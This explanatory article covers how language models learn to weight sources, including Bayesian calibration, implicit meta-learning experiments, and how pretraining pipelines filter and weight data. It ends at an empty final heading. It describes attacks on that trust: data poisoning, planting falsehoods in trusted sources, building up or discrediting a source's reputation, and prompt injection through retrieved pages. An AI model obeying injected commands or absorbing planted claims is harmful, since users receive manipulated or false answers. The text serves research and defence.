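# How AI systems learn to trust sources, how that trust is exploited, and how it can be matched to reliability

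## What it means for an AI system to trust a source

A language model is a computer program that generates text. Nearly everything it can state about the world comes from documents that people or other programs wrote, such as encyclopaedia articles, news reports, company websites, forum posts and database entries. Some of these documents are wrong. Chatbots and AI search engines, which run on language models, give some documents more weight than others, and these differences matter to anyone who relies on the answers or wants to influence them.

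The *source* of a document is the website, publisher, author, database or data provider it comes from. *Source reliability* is the probability that a source's claim on a given kind of question is true. *Trust* is how much a source's statement changes what the system answers or believes. What a system "believes" here means the probability its output gives to a claim. Neither "trust" nor "believes" implies feelings. *Trust calibration* is how closely a system's trust in a source matches the source's reliability.

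Trust in this sense can be a number. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, ask a model a question with a numerical answer, then tell it that a named website gives a different figure, and ask again. They describe the change with a simple formula:

posterior = prior + α × (claim − prior)

The prior is the model's first answer, the posterior is its second, and α is the trust weight. If the model first answers 40, the website gives 60, and the model then answers 55, α is 0.75. The website has no effect when α is 0, and the model adopts the website's figure when α is 1.

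### How documents reach a model

Developers train a language model in stages. The model consists largely of adjustable numbers, often billions, called *weights*. In *pretraining*, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous and varied body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. *Fine-tuning* adjusts the weights further on a smaller dataset that developers choose for a purpose, such as following instructions. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) reports that this dataset is often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus and usually narrower in subject. Some developers add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, called *midtraining*.

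The Olmo models, whose developers publish their methods, give an idea of the scale of training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a midtraining phase of 100 billion tokens, which the team regarded as high-quality and sampled from a pool of about 2.2 trillion. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which covers a later variant, lists three rounds of further training: on long written-out reasoning, on direct responses to instructions, and on pairs of answers in which one is preferable. The finished model retains what it learned as small changes spread across its weights, not as a library of documents, and there is usually no record of which document caused which change.

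*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) gives a model documents when a question is asked. A search component picks a handful that seem to match the question from a collection or the web. Software adds them to the model's input, and the model uses both the question and the documents to write its answer. Its weights don't change. Developers use RAG because, as *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) points out, models that rely on memory alone often fabricate. But retrieval also creates *knowledge conflicts*, in which two retrieved documents contradict each other or a document contradicts what the model learned in training.

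### Two places where trust sits

Some of a system's trust is in its weights. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, say that a model *internalises* a training document if it later treats the content as true when answering related questions. For example, a model that has only memorised the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" can complete it, but a model that has internalised it directs a traveller looking for the tower to Rome. They suggest that models might internalise some sources more than others because knowing what a Wikipedia article contains is probably more useful for predicting other texts than knowing what a post on the message board 4chan contains. Their experiments on artificial data showed that ordinary training can make a model internalise later documents of one kind more than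 those of another, an effect they call implicit meta-learning.

The rest of the trust lies in how the system handles its input. Part of this comes before the model reads anything, since a source that the search component never selects has no influence on the answer. The model then weighs what it has received. To isolate this second step, Schuster and colleagues show a model two tables that disagree about an invented person or building, first without sources and then with a different source attached to each, such as a newspaper and a social media user. The change in the probability of each answer is the effect of the source alone, because the model cannot have learned anything about the invented person or building in training.

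An error is easier to correct in a model's input than in its weights. Deleting a page from a search index ends its influence on later answers, whereas a falsehood in the weights generally stays until someone trains the model further. The weights also affect how the model treats its input, since it learned in training what to make of a newspaper's name.

### Claims and instructions

A retrieved page can also steer a system by containing a command, such as an order to ignore the user's question and recommend a certain product. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. It is a separate problem from trust in a source's claims and needs a different remedy. A system should not obey a command in a web page, whoever wrote it, because the page is only material for an answer, but it should weigh the page's claims by the reliability of their source rather than ignore them all. A filter that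 looks for commands will also miss a page that simply states a falsehood. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe the spread of misinformation from poor websites as a kind of latent "indirect prompt injection", which is a fair description of the channel but blurs the difference between commands and claims.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used coin tosses to test whether models distinguish testimony from instruction. The model read either that a source whose past reports were accurate 95% (or 55%) of the time had given a certain figure for the chance of heads, or an instruction to assume that figure. It then saw sixteen new tosses. The source's figure is testimony, which an ideal observer discounts from the start and drops once the tosses contradict it. The instructed figure is a constraint, and if the constraint is at its strongest, the tosses should not change the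 figure.

When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, none of the models revised the figure given as an instruction, while five of the six that the team ran locally revised the figure given by a source. This distinction was fragile, because four models also revised the instructed figure when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. Only one of the six, Qwen3-32B, both discounted the source's statement and dropped it when it was contradicted. Smaller models distinguish instructions from sources even less clearly. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) attributed a suggested answer to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" and found that the suggestion still made that answer somewhat more likely on average. In some of the written reasoning they examined, the model had mistaken the suggestion for an instruction.

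### How much trust a source deserves

Bayes' rule, the probability formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much to trust a source whose reliability is known. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 10%, and a source is right 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. For 1,000 such claims, the source's statements would divide as follows.

| | Source asserts the claim | Source denies the claim | Total |
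|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Claim is false | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The source is right in 900 cases out of 1,000. Yet of the 180 claims it asserts, only 90 are true, because false claims were so much more common to begin with. Its assertion therefore lifts the claim from 10% to 50%:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

A system that assumes the same source is right 99% of the time gives the claim a probability of 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.009), or about 92%. This is overtrust, because the system is nearly certain of claims that are true half the time. A system that assumes the source is right only 60% of the time arrives at 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36), or about 14%, and undertrusts the source by dismissing claims that are true half the time. If a system assumes the source is right 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, the probability stays at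 10%.

Odds make the effects of different reliabilities easier to compare. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and an assertion from a source of reliability q multiplies the odds by q/(1 − q). That factor is 1.5 at 60%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%, so raising reliability from 90% to 99% makes every assertion eleven times as strong. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) gives the logarithm of this factor, log(q/(1 − q)), as the most a report can be worth. In its experiment, a model has to work out which of two urns a chip came from, and a reporter helps by announcing the colour of another chip. Unless the urns are perfectly distinct, the colour is only a clue to the urn, so the report is worth less than the maximum.

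Errors in trust grow when sources agree. If a second source, also right 90% of the time, asserts the claim, the claim's probability should rise from 50% to 90%. The overtrusting system's estimate rises from 92% to 99.9%, and the undertrusting system's from 14% to 20%. These calculations assume independence, which *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* defines as each source's report being unaffected by what the others report. If one site copies another, its report isn't independent and shouldn't raise the probability any further.

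The shift also depends on the number of possible answers. For a question with four options, Guo and colleagues derive a shift of log(3r/(1 − r)) for a source that is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. The shift is zero at r = 25%. A source that is right half the time provides no information on a yes-or-no question, but with four options it triples the odds of the option it names. Below 25%, naming an option lowers that option's odds.

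Bayes' rule sets a standard for how models should update their beliefs, but Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, found that language models do not consistently follow it when evidence varies in reliability. The rule also needs a sound estimate of reliability. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) compared Bayesian updating with simply believing the latest statement, in a small synthetic test without any language model. When every statement had the same reliability value, the Bayesian method scored 67.1 and the simpler method 73.5. When the values reflected each source's actual reliability, the Bayesian method scored 100 and the simpler method 74.3. When less reliable sources were given higher values, weighting by reliability did harm.

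Trust can therefore fail in two ways, which Ashkinaze and colleagues separate. A model may misjudge how reliable a source is, or it may judge reliability well enough but fail to apply that judgement when it answers. A model that responds to a label stating a source's reliability is not necessarily calibrated, because the label may be false. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) told models that a source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, but the source gave a wrong answer in every case. Following the label closely in such a test shows only that a model is sensitive to stated reliability.

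### Reliability is seldom known, and it varies by subject

The worked example supplies the 90% figure, but in practice a system has to estimate it, partly from the same statements it is trying to assess. Suppose a source is equally likely to be perfectly truthful or to answer by coin toss, and it asserts the claim that started at 10%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the claim rises to 25%, while the probability that the source is truthful falls from 50% to about 17%, because a source that answers by coin toss is more likely than a truthful one to assert an unlikely claim.

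A single score per source is a simplification. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that Drugs.com is more credible on drugs than on films, and they kept to news sites because ratings by source and subject do not exist at scale. If a website is right 95% of the time about medicines and 60% about films, and publishes nine claims about medicines for every one about films, its overall score is 91.5%. A system that applies this score to a film claim it initially gives a 10% chance of being true would raise that chance to about 54%, when it should be 14%. Reliability also combines competence with honesty. A manufacturer may know its product better than anyone and still have reason to overstate what it does.

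### Three ways to exploit trust

An attacker who wants a system to give false answers can change the weights through *data poisoning*, which means placing content in training data to change what the trained model does. The attacker can also change the input by planting pages for the search component to find. In each case, there are three ways to exploit trust.

One way to exploit an AI system's trust is to plant a false statement in a source it already trusts, for instance by editing a respected encyclopaedia or breaking into a publisher's website. The system still treats the statement as 90% reliable, because that is how it rates the source. Scoring sources more accurately helps little, because the source's record is good. Someone has to check the claim itself, or where it came from.

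Another is to build trust for a new source. A website can publish accurate, easily checked material until systems give it weight, and then add the falsehood it was set up to spread. If its assumed reliability has risen from 50% to 90% by then, its assertion raises the probability of the claim in the example from 10% to 50%. Scoring by source and not by subject makes this easier, because a record earned on easy questions carries over to the subject of the falsehood. Several sites can also appear to confirm one another. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that support that only seems consistent might easily poison a model, and that this could happen by accident if conspiracy theories or misunderstandings are widespread in the data.

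The remaining way is to discredit a good source. If an attacker gets a system to treat a 90% reliable source as 60% reliable, a true claim from it reaches a probability of only 14% in the example, and the system may never pass it on. The attacker doesn't need to say anything about the claim. At least in principle, the attack is stronger when the system is uncertain how reliable the source is. If the system already confidently believes a falsehood, it will find the honest source's correction improbable and count it as evidence against the source.

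## How ordinary training teaches a model which sources to learn from

Developers decide some of a model's trust in sources when they select and label its training data. Training itself may produce some of the rest, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggested with their comparison of Wikipedia and 4chan. They tested the idea in a 2024 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, using invented sources, which let them set how reliable each one was.

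### The two-stage experiment

*Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes the design. The data cover the gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality of 4,000 famous people. An alias, a random string of five characters, replaces each person's name. A *question-answer pair* contains a question about one of these facts for an alias, and the answer. A *definition* is a statement that an alias stands for a particular person. Each definition also contains a *tag*, another random string, which represents the source.

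The team fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion weights, in two stages. In stage 1, each definition follows one of two tags. Definitions after the reliable tag always agree with the question-answer pairs, and those after the unreliable tag never do. For example, the model sees the reliable tag followed by "xyz Cleopatra", which makes xyz an alias for Cleopatra, and it sees in separate examples that xyz was a queen and was born in the 1st century BC. After the unreliable tag it sees "abc Socrates", but the answers about abc describe someone who lived in the nineteenth century. The model goes through this material 20 times. Definitions and questions never appear in the same input, so the model can connect them only through its weights.

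The alias "bgn" does not occur in stage 1. Stage 2 trains the model on the reliable tag followed by "bgn Darwin", and on the unreliable tag followed by "qwe Curie". The data contains no questions about either alias, so nothing in it supports or contradicts either definition. After ten passes through the stage 2 definitions, the team asks the model questions about each alias, such as when bgn was born or where bgn lived. An answer about bgn counts as correct if it is true of Darwin, and an answer about qwe counts as correct if it is true of Curie.

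The full design divides the 4,000 people as follows.

| Group | People | Definition in training | Questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, reliable tag | 1,000 | Names the right person | Yes |
| Stage 1, unreliable tag | 1,000 | Names the wrong person | Yes |
| Stage 1, alias only | 400 | None | Yes |
| Stage 1, real name kept | 400 | None | Yes |
| Stage 2, reliable tag | 400 | Names the person the test assumes | No |
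| Stage 2, unreliable tag | 400 | Names the person the test assumes | No |
| Alias absent from training | 400 | None | No |

The model answered more questions correctly about aliases like bgn than about aliases like qwe. The two kinds of definition have the same form and the same amount of support, and differ only in what their tags accompanied in stage 1. Stage 1 therefore changed how much the model learned from later documents of each kind, an effect called implicit meta-learning. The team repeated the experiment 20 times with new tags, new aliases and a new division of the people, so the result does not depend on a particular choice of strings.

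The model had memorised both kinds of definition equally well, since its error in predicting their text was essentially the same for both tags. But it used one kind more than the other to answer questions, and this gap widened considerably when the team asked a kind of question that had not occurred in training, such as "What is the name of xyz?" The effect is therefore less likely to be specific to the six practised questions.

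Merging the two stages into one produced an effect of about the same size, but the team considers this version less clean because the two sets of data can interact in unknown ways. In another variant, the team placed each definition directly before its question. The model learned to rely on definitions with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable tag, including for new aliases. This is much less surprising, because the tag is in the model's input when it answers. In the main experiment, the question doesn't include the tag, so the model's treatment of bgn must come from how training on a definition changed its weights earlier.

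### When the tag is only mostly right

Real sources are never wholly reliable or wholly unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore varied the share of reliable-tag definitions that were true, and made the same share of unreliable-tag definitions false. At 50%, the tag carries no information, and it did not affect how much the model used a definition. The model still used definitions more when they matched the question-answer pairs. As the share rose, so did the gap between how much the model used reliable-tag and unreliable-tag definitions.

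At 95%, the tag mattered more than whether a definition was true. When asked who an alias was, the model used false definitions under the reliable tag more than true definitions under the unreliable tag. For example, the reliable tag might introduce xyz as Cleopatra, while the five answers about xyz in training describe a male scientist. The answers in this dataset are never wrong, so a careful reader would drop the definition as soon as one answer contradicted it, but the model leaned towards the definition.

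This is overtrust in the sense of the previous section. It also shows that a model can correctly trust more reliable sources more and still get the size of the difference wrong. The experiment did not fully measure calibration, which would require comparing the weight the model gave each tag with the weight Bayes' rule would give it. But when a source was right 95% of the time, the model accepted its errors despite direct evidence against them. An attacker who plants a falsehood in a respected source would hope for this result.

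### Where the effect appears

The effect depends a good deal on word order. The main experiment puts the tag first, then the alias, then the person. The effect also appears when the alias comes first and the tag second. When the tag comes last, after the alias and the person, the effect is weaker on the kinds of question the model practised and not significant when the model is asked to name the person.

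If the person comes before the alias, the effect mostly disappears. Krasheninnikov and colleagues link this to the *reversal curse*, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. One of these orders (person, alias, tag) did produce an apparent gap between the tags in stage 2. However, the model had shown no significant difference between the tags in stage 1, and in stage 2 its accuracy was falling both under the unreliable tag and on aliases it had never seen. The team suspects a different mechanism, and this case shouldn't count as support for implicit meta-learning.

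The effect is stronger in larger models. It appears in the 1-billion-weight version of Pythia, which the team used for some further tests. Size probably matters because the task depends on general knowledge. A model that has not learned roughly when Socrates lived cannot detect that "abc Socrates" clashes with answers about the nineteenth century.

A much smaller model also showed the effect when the task needed no such knowledge. The team trained a network from scratch with only 19 million weights, not counting those that represent its vocabulary. Each alias stood for a number from 0 to 99, and each question asked whether that number was in a list of eight. With more than twelve questions per alias, the model's accuracy could reach 99%, but true definitions stopped helping and the tags had no influence in either stage, because the questions alone gave the model enough evidence. This fits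 the idea that a model learns to use a kind of document only when it helps the model predict something it could not predict otherwise.

Results from other language models are mixed:

- Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models show the effect on the data about famous people.

- On a harder dataset about books, films and other creative works, Pythia-2.8B shows the effect for every type of question, but only the largest GPT-Neo model does.

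- T5-3B, which reads its input with one component and writes its answer with another, is a doubtful case. With two-stage training, the effect appears on the famous people and not on the creative works. With single-stage training there is a gap on both datasets, but accuracy falls as training goes on, and the team says it is unclear what is happening. T5 also almost never manages to name the person behind an alias.

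The effect also appears in vision. The team arranged images of handwritten digits in a three-by-three grid, which served as the alias, and used a grid of labels as the person. A row of black and white squares along the top of the image served as the tag. A definition revealed all nine labels, while a question highlighted one digit and asked for its label. The network, an image classifier with 28.6 million weights, did much better on new grids whose definitions had carried the reliable pattern, as long as the training data contained at least 50 pairs of grids and labels. The gap grew with the number of pairs.

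The effect does not require repeating identical examples, at least in the image test. The program drew a fresh batch at every step, so the network almost certainly never saw exactly the same image twice. This answers an objection to the language experiments, which show the model the same examples 10 or 20 times, whereas developers usually train on most web text only once or a few times.

### Did the model learn trust or distrust?

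A gap between the two tags could arise because stage 1 taught the model to learn more from text with the reliable tag, or less from text with the unreliable one. Telling these apart requires a baseline, and the natural choice is a third tag that never occurred in stage 1. The main experiment has only two tags, so it provides only indirect evidence on this question.

The results of stage 1 suggest that the model accepts definitions by default and had to learn distrust. False definitions made its answers slightly worse than no definition at all, so it had absorbed them to some extent, even though they were useless for predicting the answers. A model that started out neutral and learned to trust only what had proved useful would have ignored them.

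However, training did seem to affect the reliable tag in particular. In his July 2024 summary of the paper, the lead author writes that stage 1 makes updates on reliable-tag definitions more similar to updates on the matching questions. That looks like learned trust, although the summary doesn't compare the reliable tag with an unfamiliar one.

This evidence does not show whether the effect comes more from trust or from distrust. The difference matters because models that accept unfamiliar sources by default may be easier to exploit. An attacker with a new website may not need to build a reputation, and may only have to avoid looking like a source the model has learned to discount.

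### Why it happens

The result is puzzling because nothing in stage 2 rewards it. The model is trained only to predict the text of the definitions, and it does this equally well for both tags. Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss three explanations but consider none of them settled.

**Learned meaning.** Perhaps the model learns in stage 1 that the reliable tag means "is" and the unreliable tag means "isn't". It then reads in stage 2 that bgn is Darwin and that qwe isn't Curie, and answers accordingly. Knowing what a tag means helps a model when the tag is in its input, but it is less clear why training on "qwe isn't Curie" should change the weights in a way that leaves later answers about qwe unaffected, since training rewards only the correct prediction of that sentence. The team calls this explanation an interpretation, partly because it would not have let anyone predict the result beforehand.

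The stage 1 results also count against the literal version, because false definitions pulled answers the wrong way. If the model had fully understood the unreliable tag as "isn't", those definitions would have been harmless or even slightly useful, since each one rules out a person. At most, the model learned something weaker, such as "this is less likely to be true".

On the **selective retrieval** account, the model stores definitions from the two tags in slightly different ways. In stage 1, it learns to use the reliable ones when it answers and ignore the others. It stores new definitions in stage 2 like earlier ones with the same tag, so it treats them the same way. The weights then contain both kinds of definition, and the model suppresses those with the unreliable tag when it answers a question.

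To suppress unreliable definitions when answering, the model would need some trace of which tag each alias came with. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for this trace with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect a given piece of information in a model's internal activity. When definitions followed the standard order of tag, alias and person, the probe failed to find it, even though implicit meta-learning was present. They conclude that the model probably does not suppress the unreliable definitions at question time, and that the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete as stated. The failed probe isn't conclusive, because a model may hold information in a form that a simple classifier cannot read, but it makes it more likely that the effect arises when the model learns the definitions than when it answers questions.

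**Gradient alignment.** Training changes a model's weights by small steps. For each example, the *gradient* is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which the model's error on that example rises fastest. The training procedure moves the weights a short distance the opposite way. Let g_D be the gradient for a definition, g_Q the gradient for a question about the same alias, and η the size of the step. By ordinary calculus, one plain gradient step on the definition changes the error on the question by approximately

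−η (g_D · g_Q)

where g_D · g_Q is the inner product of the two gradients, found by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. If it is positive, learning the definition also improves the answer to the question. If it is zero, the model memorises the definition and its answer stays the same. The gradient alignment hypothesis holds that stage 1 brings the weights to a point where reliable-tag definitions and their questions have gradients in similar directions, and that this carries over to new aliases.

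To check this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues computed the average alignment for the stage 2 definitions after stage 1, before the model had trained on any of them:

alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ ρ(∇Defᵢ, ∇QAᵢⱼ)

Here n is the number of definitions, k is the number of questions per definition, ∇ is the gradient, and ρ is a measure of how similar two gradients are. New definitions under the reliable tag were better aligned with their questions than those under the unreliable tag when ρ was the inner product or the cosine of the angle between the gradients. When ρ was the squared distance between the gradients, there was no difference, or possibly a difference in the opposite direction.

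The team attributes the discrepancy to the length of the gradients. The squared distance between two gradients a and b equals |a|² + |b|² − 2(a · b), so if the gradients get longer, the distance can grow even as the inner product grows. Gradients were longer under the reliable tag for both definitions and questions.

These measurements are good evidence that stage 1 changes how the model will learn from documents it hasn't seen yet. But under the formula for a single step, a larger inner product is nearly the same thing as more internalisation, so the finding restates the effect in terms of gradients without explaining why stage 1 produces it. The measurements also don't rule out selective retrieval. If the model tends to answer using the place where it stores reliable-tag definitions, then writing a new definition there will change its answers, and the gradients will line up for that reason.

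The proposed cause is a known side effect of training in small batches. Each training step uses a batch of examples, and earlier theoretical work found that this favours weights at which different batches have similar gradients, especially when batches are small. To test this explanation, the team trained Pythia-1B to convergence with a range of batch sizes. The effect weakened as batches grew and practically disappeared when every step used the whole dataset.

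This is the best support for the hypothesis, but it has two weak points. The trend may reverse at a batch size of 32, which the theory does not predict. The theory also concerns the squared distance between gradients, the one measure that showed no advantage for new definitions under the reliable tag, although it did behave as expected for definitions the model had trained on in stage 1. Small batches probably contribute to implicit meta-learning, but it isn't established how they affect new definitions.

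### From random strings to newspapers

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran a related experiment using invented newspaper names, which are more like real sources than random strings are. They made up 1,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer. Then they wrote conflicting biographies of the same person. Some began with "According to" and the name of a newspaper from group A, and the others named a newspaper from group B.

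For some of the people, the training data also included biographies that named no newspaper, and most of these agreed with group A. For the rest, the data contained only the two conflicting versions. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on all the data together and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability for the people in this second set. When the additional biographies supported the two groups equally, the model favoured neither group's version. The larger the share that agreed with group A, the more often the model favoured group A's version for people on whom there was no other evidence.

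The model could also use a subtler sign of the source. In another version, every biography cited the same publication, *Global News*, but the volume numbers were below 1,000 for one group and above 1,000 for the other. The model again learned to prefer the group that usually agreed with the rest of the data, which means it had learned to compare the volume numbers with 1,000.

The model's internal representations of newspapers from the same group moved together when the newspaper's name came at the start of a biography, but not when it came at the end. This type of language model reads from left to right, so a name at the end cannot affect how it processes the claims before it. A tag at the end also had a weaker effect in the experiment with aliases. This is one reason why developers who attach web-domain labels to documents might put them first.

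Li and colleagues explain their results by saying that the model finds features common to documents that agree with the majority, and gives more weight to documents that have them. But if most documents in a training set repeat the same mistake, a source that repeats it will look more reliable than one that corrects it. The experiments with aliases have the same limitation, because "reliable" there means only that a definition agrees with the question-answer pairs. In both cases the model learns which sources help it predict the rest of its training data, which is a guide to their accuracy only to the extent that the rest of the data is accurate.

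In the same study, Llama 2 already preferred some styles of text before any training on source names, a hint that it had learned these preferences from natural data. When newspaper-style biographies contradicted biographies in the style of a novel, the model favoured the newspaper version in 63.9% of test statements, where 50% would mean no preference. It favoured newspapers over social media posts in 60.7%, and correct spelling over poor spelling in 59.5%. It was almost neutral between newspapers and scientific reports, at 50.3%. The strength of the preference also varied by type of fact. The model favoured newspapers over novels in 80.1% of statements about birth dates but only 55.0% of those about employers.

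The preference for newspapers over novels remained, at 64.8%, when the team wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, so the models were not simply favoring statements that resembled newspaper prose. Among Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media increased with size. These models must have acquired such preferences in pretraining, since the people in the statements were invented and the models could not already have known the facts about them.

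Why pretraining produced these preferences is unclear. Newspapers may agree with other documents more often than novels do, which would make this a natural case of implicit meta-learning. Formal prose might also be easier to learn from. Li and colleagues found that the preference for newspapers over novels disappeared when the additional biographies supported both equally, and reversed when they supported novels by nine to one. This shows that agreement can override the preference, but not that agreement created it, and the team did no pretraining experiment that could settle the question.

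More recent work measured how strongly a learned marker can lead a model to act on new false claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts. Before each document, they put a "facts" label containing the fact that the document took for granted. They then put a new false fact under the label, asked related questions, and counted how often the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000.

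They also mixed in documents with true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat the label as a sign of falsehood. This precaution assumes that a model will pick up a link between a label and falsehood, as Pythia did with the unreliable tag. But their experiment doesn't replicate implicit meta-learning, because the new fact is in the model's input when it answers and its weights do not change. The experiment instead resembles the variant in which each definition appeared before its question. The belief was also shallower than one implanted by training on documents about that one fact. The model gave way more often when users challenged it and cited authorities against the belief.

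None of these experiments used natural pretraining data to test whether a source's record changes how much a model learns from its later documents. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this an important task for future work. A source's reliability is harder to learn from web text, where its record is mixed, its documents may not state where they come from, and the evidence that would confirm or refute a claim may be rare or missing. But pretraining involves far more text and usually much larger models, and the effect grew with model size in these tests. It is reasonable to expect that large models learn to treat some sources as better than others in this way, though how strongly they do so, and for which sources, is unknown.

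## How training pipelines weight and label their sources

During ordinary training, a model can learn more from some sources than from others, but it can learn only from those its developers have included. Before training starts, they decide which websites to exclude, how many pages to keep from the rest, and how often each page will appear in training. Some developers also label every document with the website it came from, so the model can tell sources apart.

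### Filtering the web

*Olmo 3* documents these choices for Dolma 3, the corpus its developers assembled for pretraining. Most of the text comes from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents. They removed sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content, then documents that were too short, too long, full of symbols or repetitive, and finally documents not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents, about 15% of the original number.

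The blocklist is the only one of these filters that judges a source as a whole. It removes sources entirely for spam or adult content, but not for inaccuracy, so a website that gives wrong medical advice can stay in. Some publishers exclude themselves. The team's own crawler for academic PDFs obeyed websites' instructions to crawlers and did not bypass paywalls, so a journal that keeps its articles behind a paywall has no direct influence by this route, however reliable it is.

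The team then removed repeated text, a step called deduplication. Deleting exact copies cut the number of web pages to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies, such as the same article under different headers, cut it to 9.8 billion. The team also removed long passages that recurred across pages. Without deduplication, the model would train on an article a thousand times if a thousand sites had copied it, as though each copy were independent confirmation. But deduplication can obscure where a text came from. Among near-copies, the team kept the one that Common Crawl had collected most recently, so if another website copies a newspaper article, the surviving version may carry that website's address.

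Some developers treat copying as a mark of quality. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a model whose developers repeated a web document three times if it had 2 to 5 duplicates, five times if it had 6 to 100, eight times if it had 101 to 1,000, and ten times if it had more. They call duplication an indirect indicator of quality and say they chose the numbers heuristically, guided by some small experiments. Under this rule, a press release on more than a thousand sites gets far more weight than an original report that nobody copied.

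A *quality classifier* then scores the documents that remain. The Dolma 3 classifier is a small program trained to tell good examples from bad ones. The good examples were mostly questions with written answers and conversations with chatbots, along with explanations from a Reddit forum. The bad examples were a sample of ordinary web text. The score therefore measures how closely a page resembles a helpful explanation. No one labelled the examples as true or false, so a clear but false article may score as well as a true one. This is one reason poisoned documents can survive filtering.

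The classifier scores pages, but in effect it weights sources. If 80% of one website's pages pass and 5% of another's do, the training data includes sixteen times as large a share of the first website.

### Mixture weights

Developers also decide how much of the training text each source will supply. These shares are the *mixture weights*, and they enter directly into the quantity that training minimises:

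L(θ) = Σₛ wₛ Lₛ(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, Lₛ is the model's average error in predicting text from source s, and wₛ is that source's share of the training text. The shares add up to 1. If a source has nₛ documents of similar length to all the others, and the model sees each of them rₛ times, then

wₛ = rₛnₛ / Σⱼ rⱼnⱼ

*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) gives a simple procedure for applying the weights. For each place in a training batch, a program picks a dataset at random according to the weights and takes the next piece of text from it. When a dataset runs out, the program shuffles it and starts again. The program may go through a small dataset with a large weight several times before it finishes a large dataset once.

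Suppose a corpus has a million documents of equal length and 10,000 of them, or 1%, come from an encyclopaedia. If training uses each encyclopaedia article five times and everything else once, the encyclopaedia supplies 50,000 of 1,040,000 documents, counting repeats, and its share rises to 4.8%. If a quality filter also removes half of the other documents, the share rises to 9.2%.

This can change which side of a dispute appears more often in the training data. If 20 ordinary pages repeat a false claim and five encyclopaedia articles correct it, the falsehood appears four times as often as the correction in the unweighted corpus. If the developers include each article five times, the model is trained on the correction 25 times and the falsehood 20 times. This gives every sentence in the encyclopaedia more influence, including its mistakes, without the developers having judged this particular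 claim.

A model learns less from seeing one article five times than from seeing five separate articles. *Olmo 3* cites earlier work in which the benefit of repeating documents fell rapidly after a handful of repetitions. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much a model retains by training small models on invented biographies, usually in varied wording. The models stored about one bit of information per parameter when the text stated each fact 100 times and about two bits when it stated each fact 1,000 times, so ten times the exposure only doubled the amount stored.

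The table shows how much text is in Dolma 3 before and after weighting. The last column is the second amount divided by the first. This ratio is an average, because the model may see some documents several times and others never.

| Source in Dolma 3 | Tokens available | Tokens in the training mix | Share of the mix | Average times seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
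| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

Web pages vary widely around their average. The team divided them into 24 topics and each topic into 20 levels of quality, then repeated the best levels more often, up to seven times. Its example leaves out the bottom 40% of pages and includes the top 5% seven times.

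To choose the weights, the Olmo team trained many very small models, each on a different mixture, and tested them on questions and tasks in areas such as science, mathematics and programming. It used the results to predict which mixture would give the lowest average error. Among web pages, this method greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software. The team got different weights when it changed the tests to emphasise question answering, mathematics or code. Other developers rely more on judgement. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents a corpus of openly licensed text, set the weights by hand and found that an automatic method did no better. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta reduced the share of subjects over-represented on the web, such as arts and entertainment, in Llama 3's training data.

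None of these methods estimates how often a source is right. A model trained on Dolma 3 processes the average mathematical page more than six times as often as the average Wikipedia article, because mathematical text improves mathematics scores. Developers tune mixture weights to improve the model's skills, but the weights are still a form of trust because they affect how much a source's statements influence the model's answers.

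### How much extra weight Wikipedia gets

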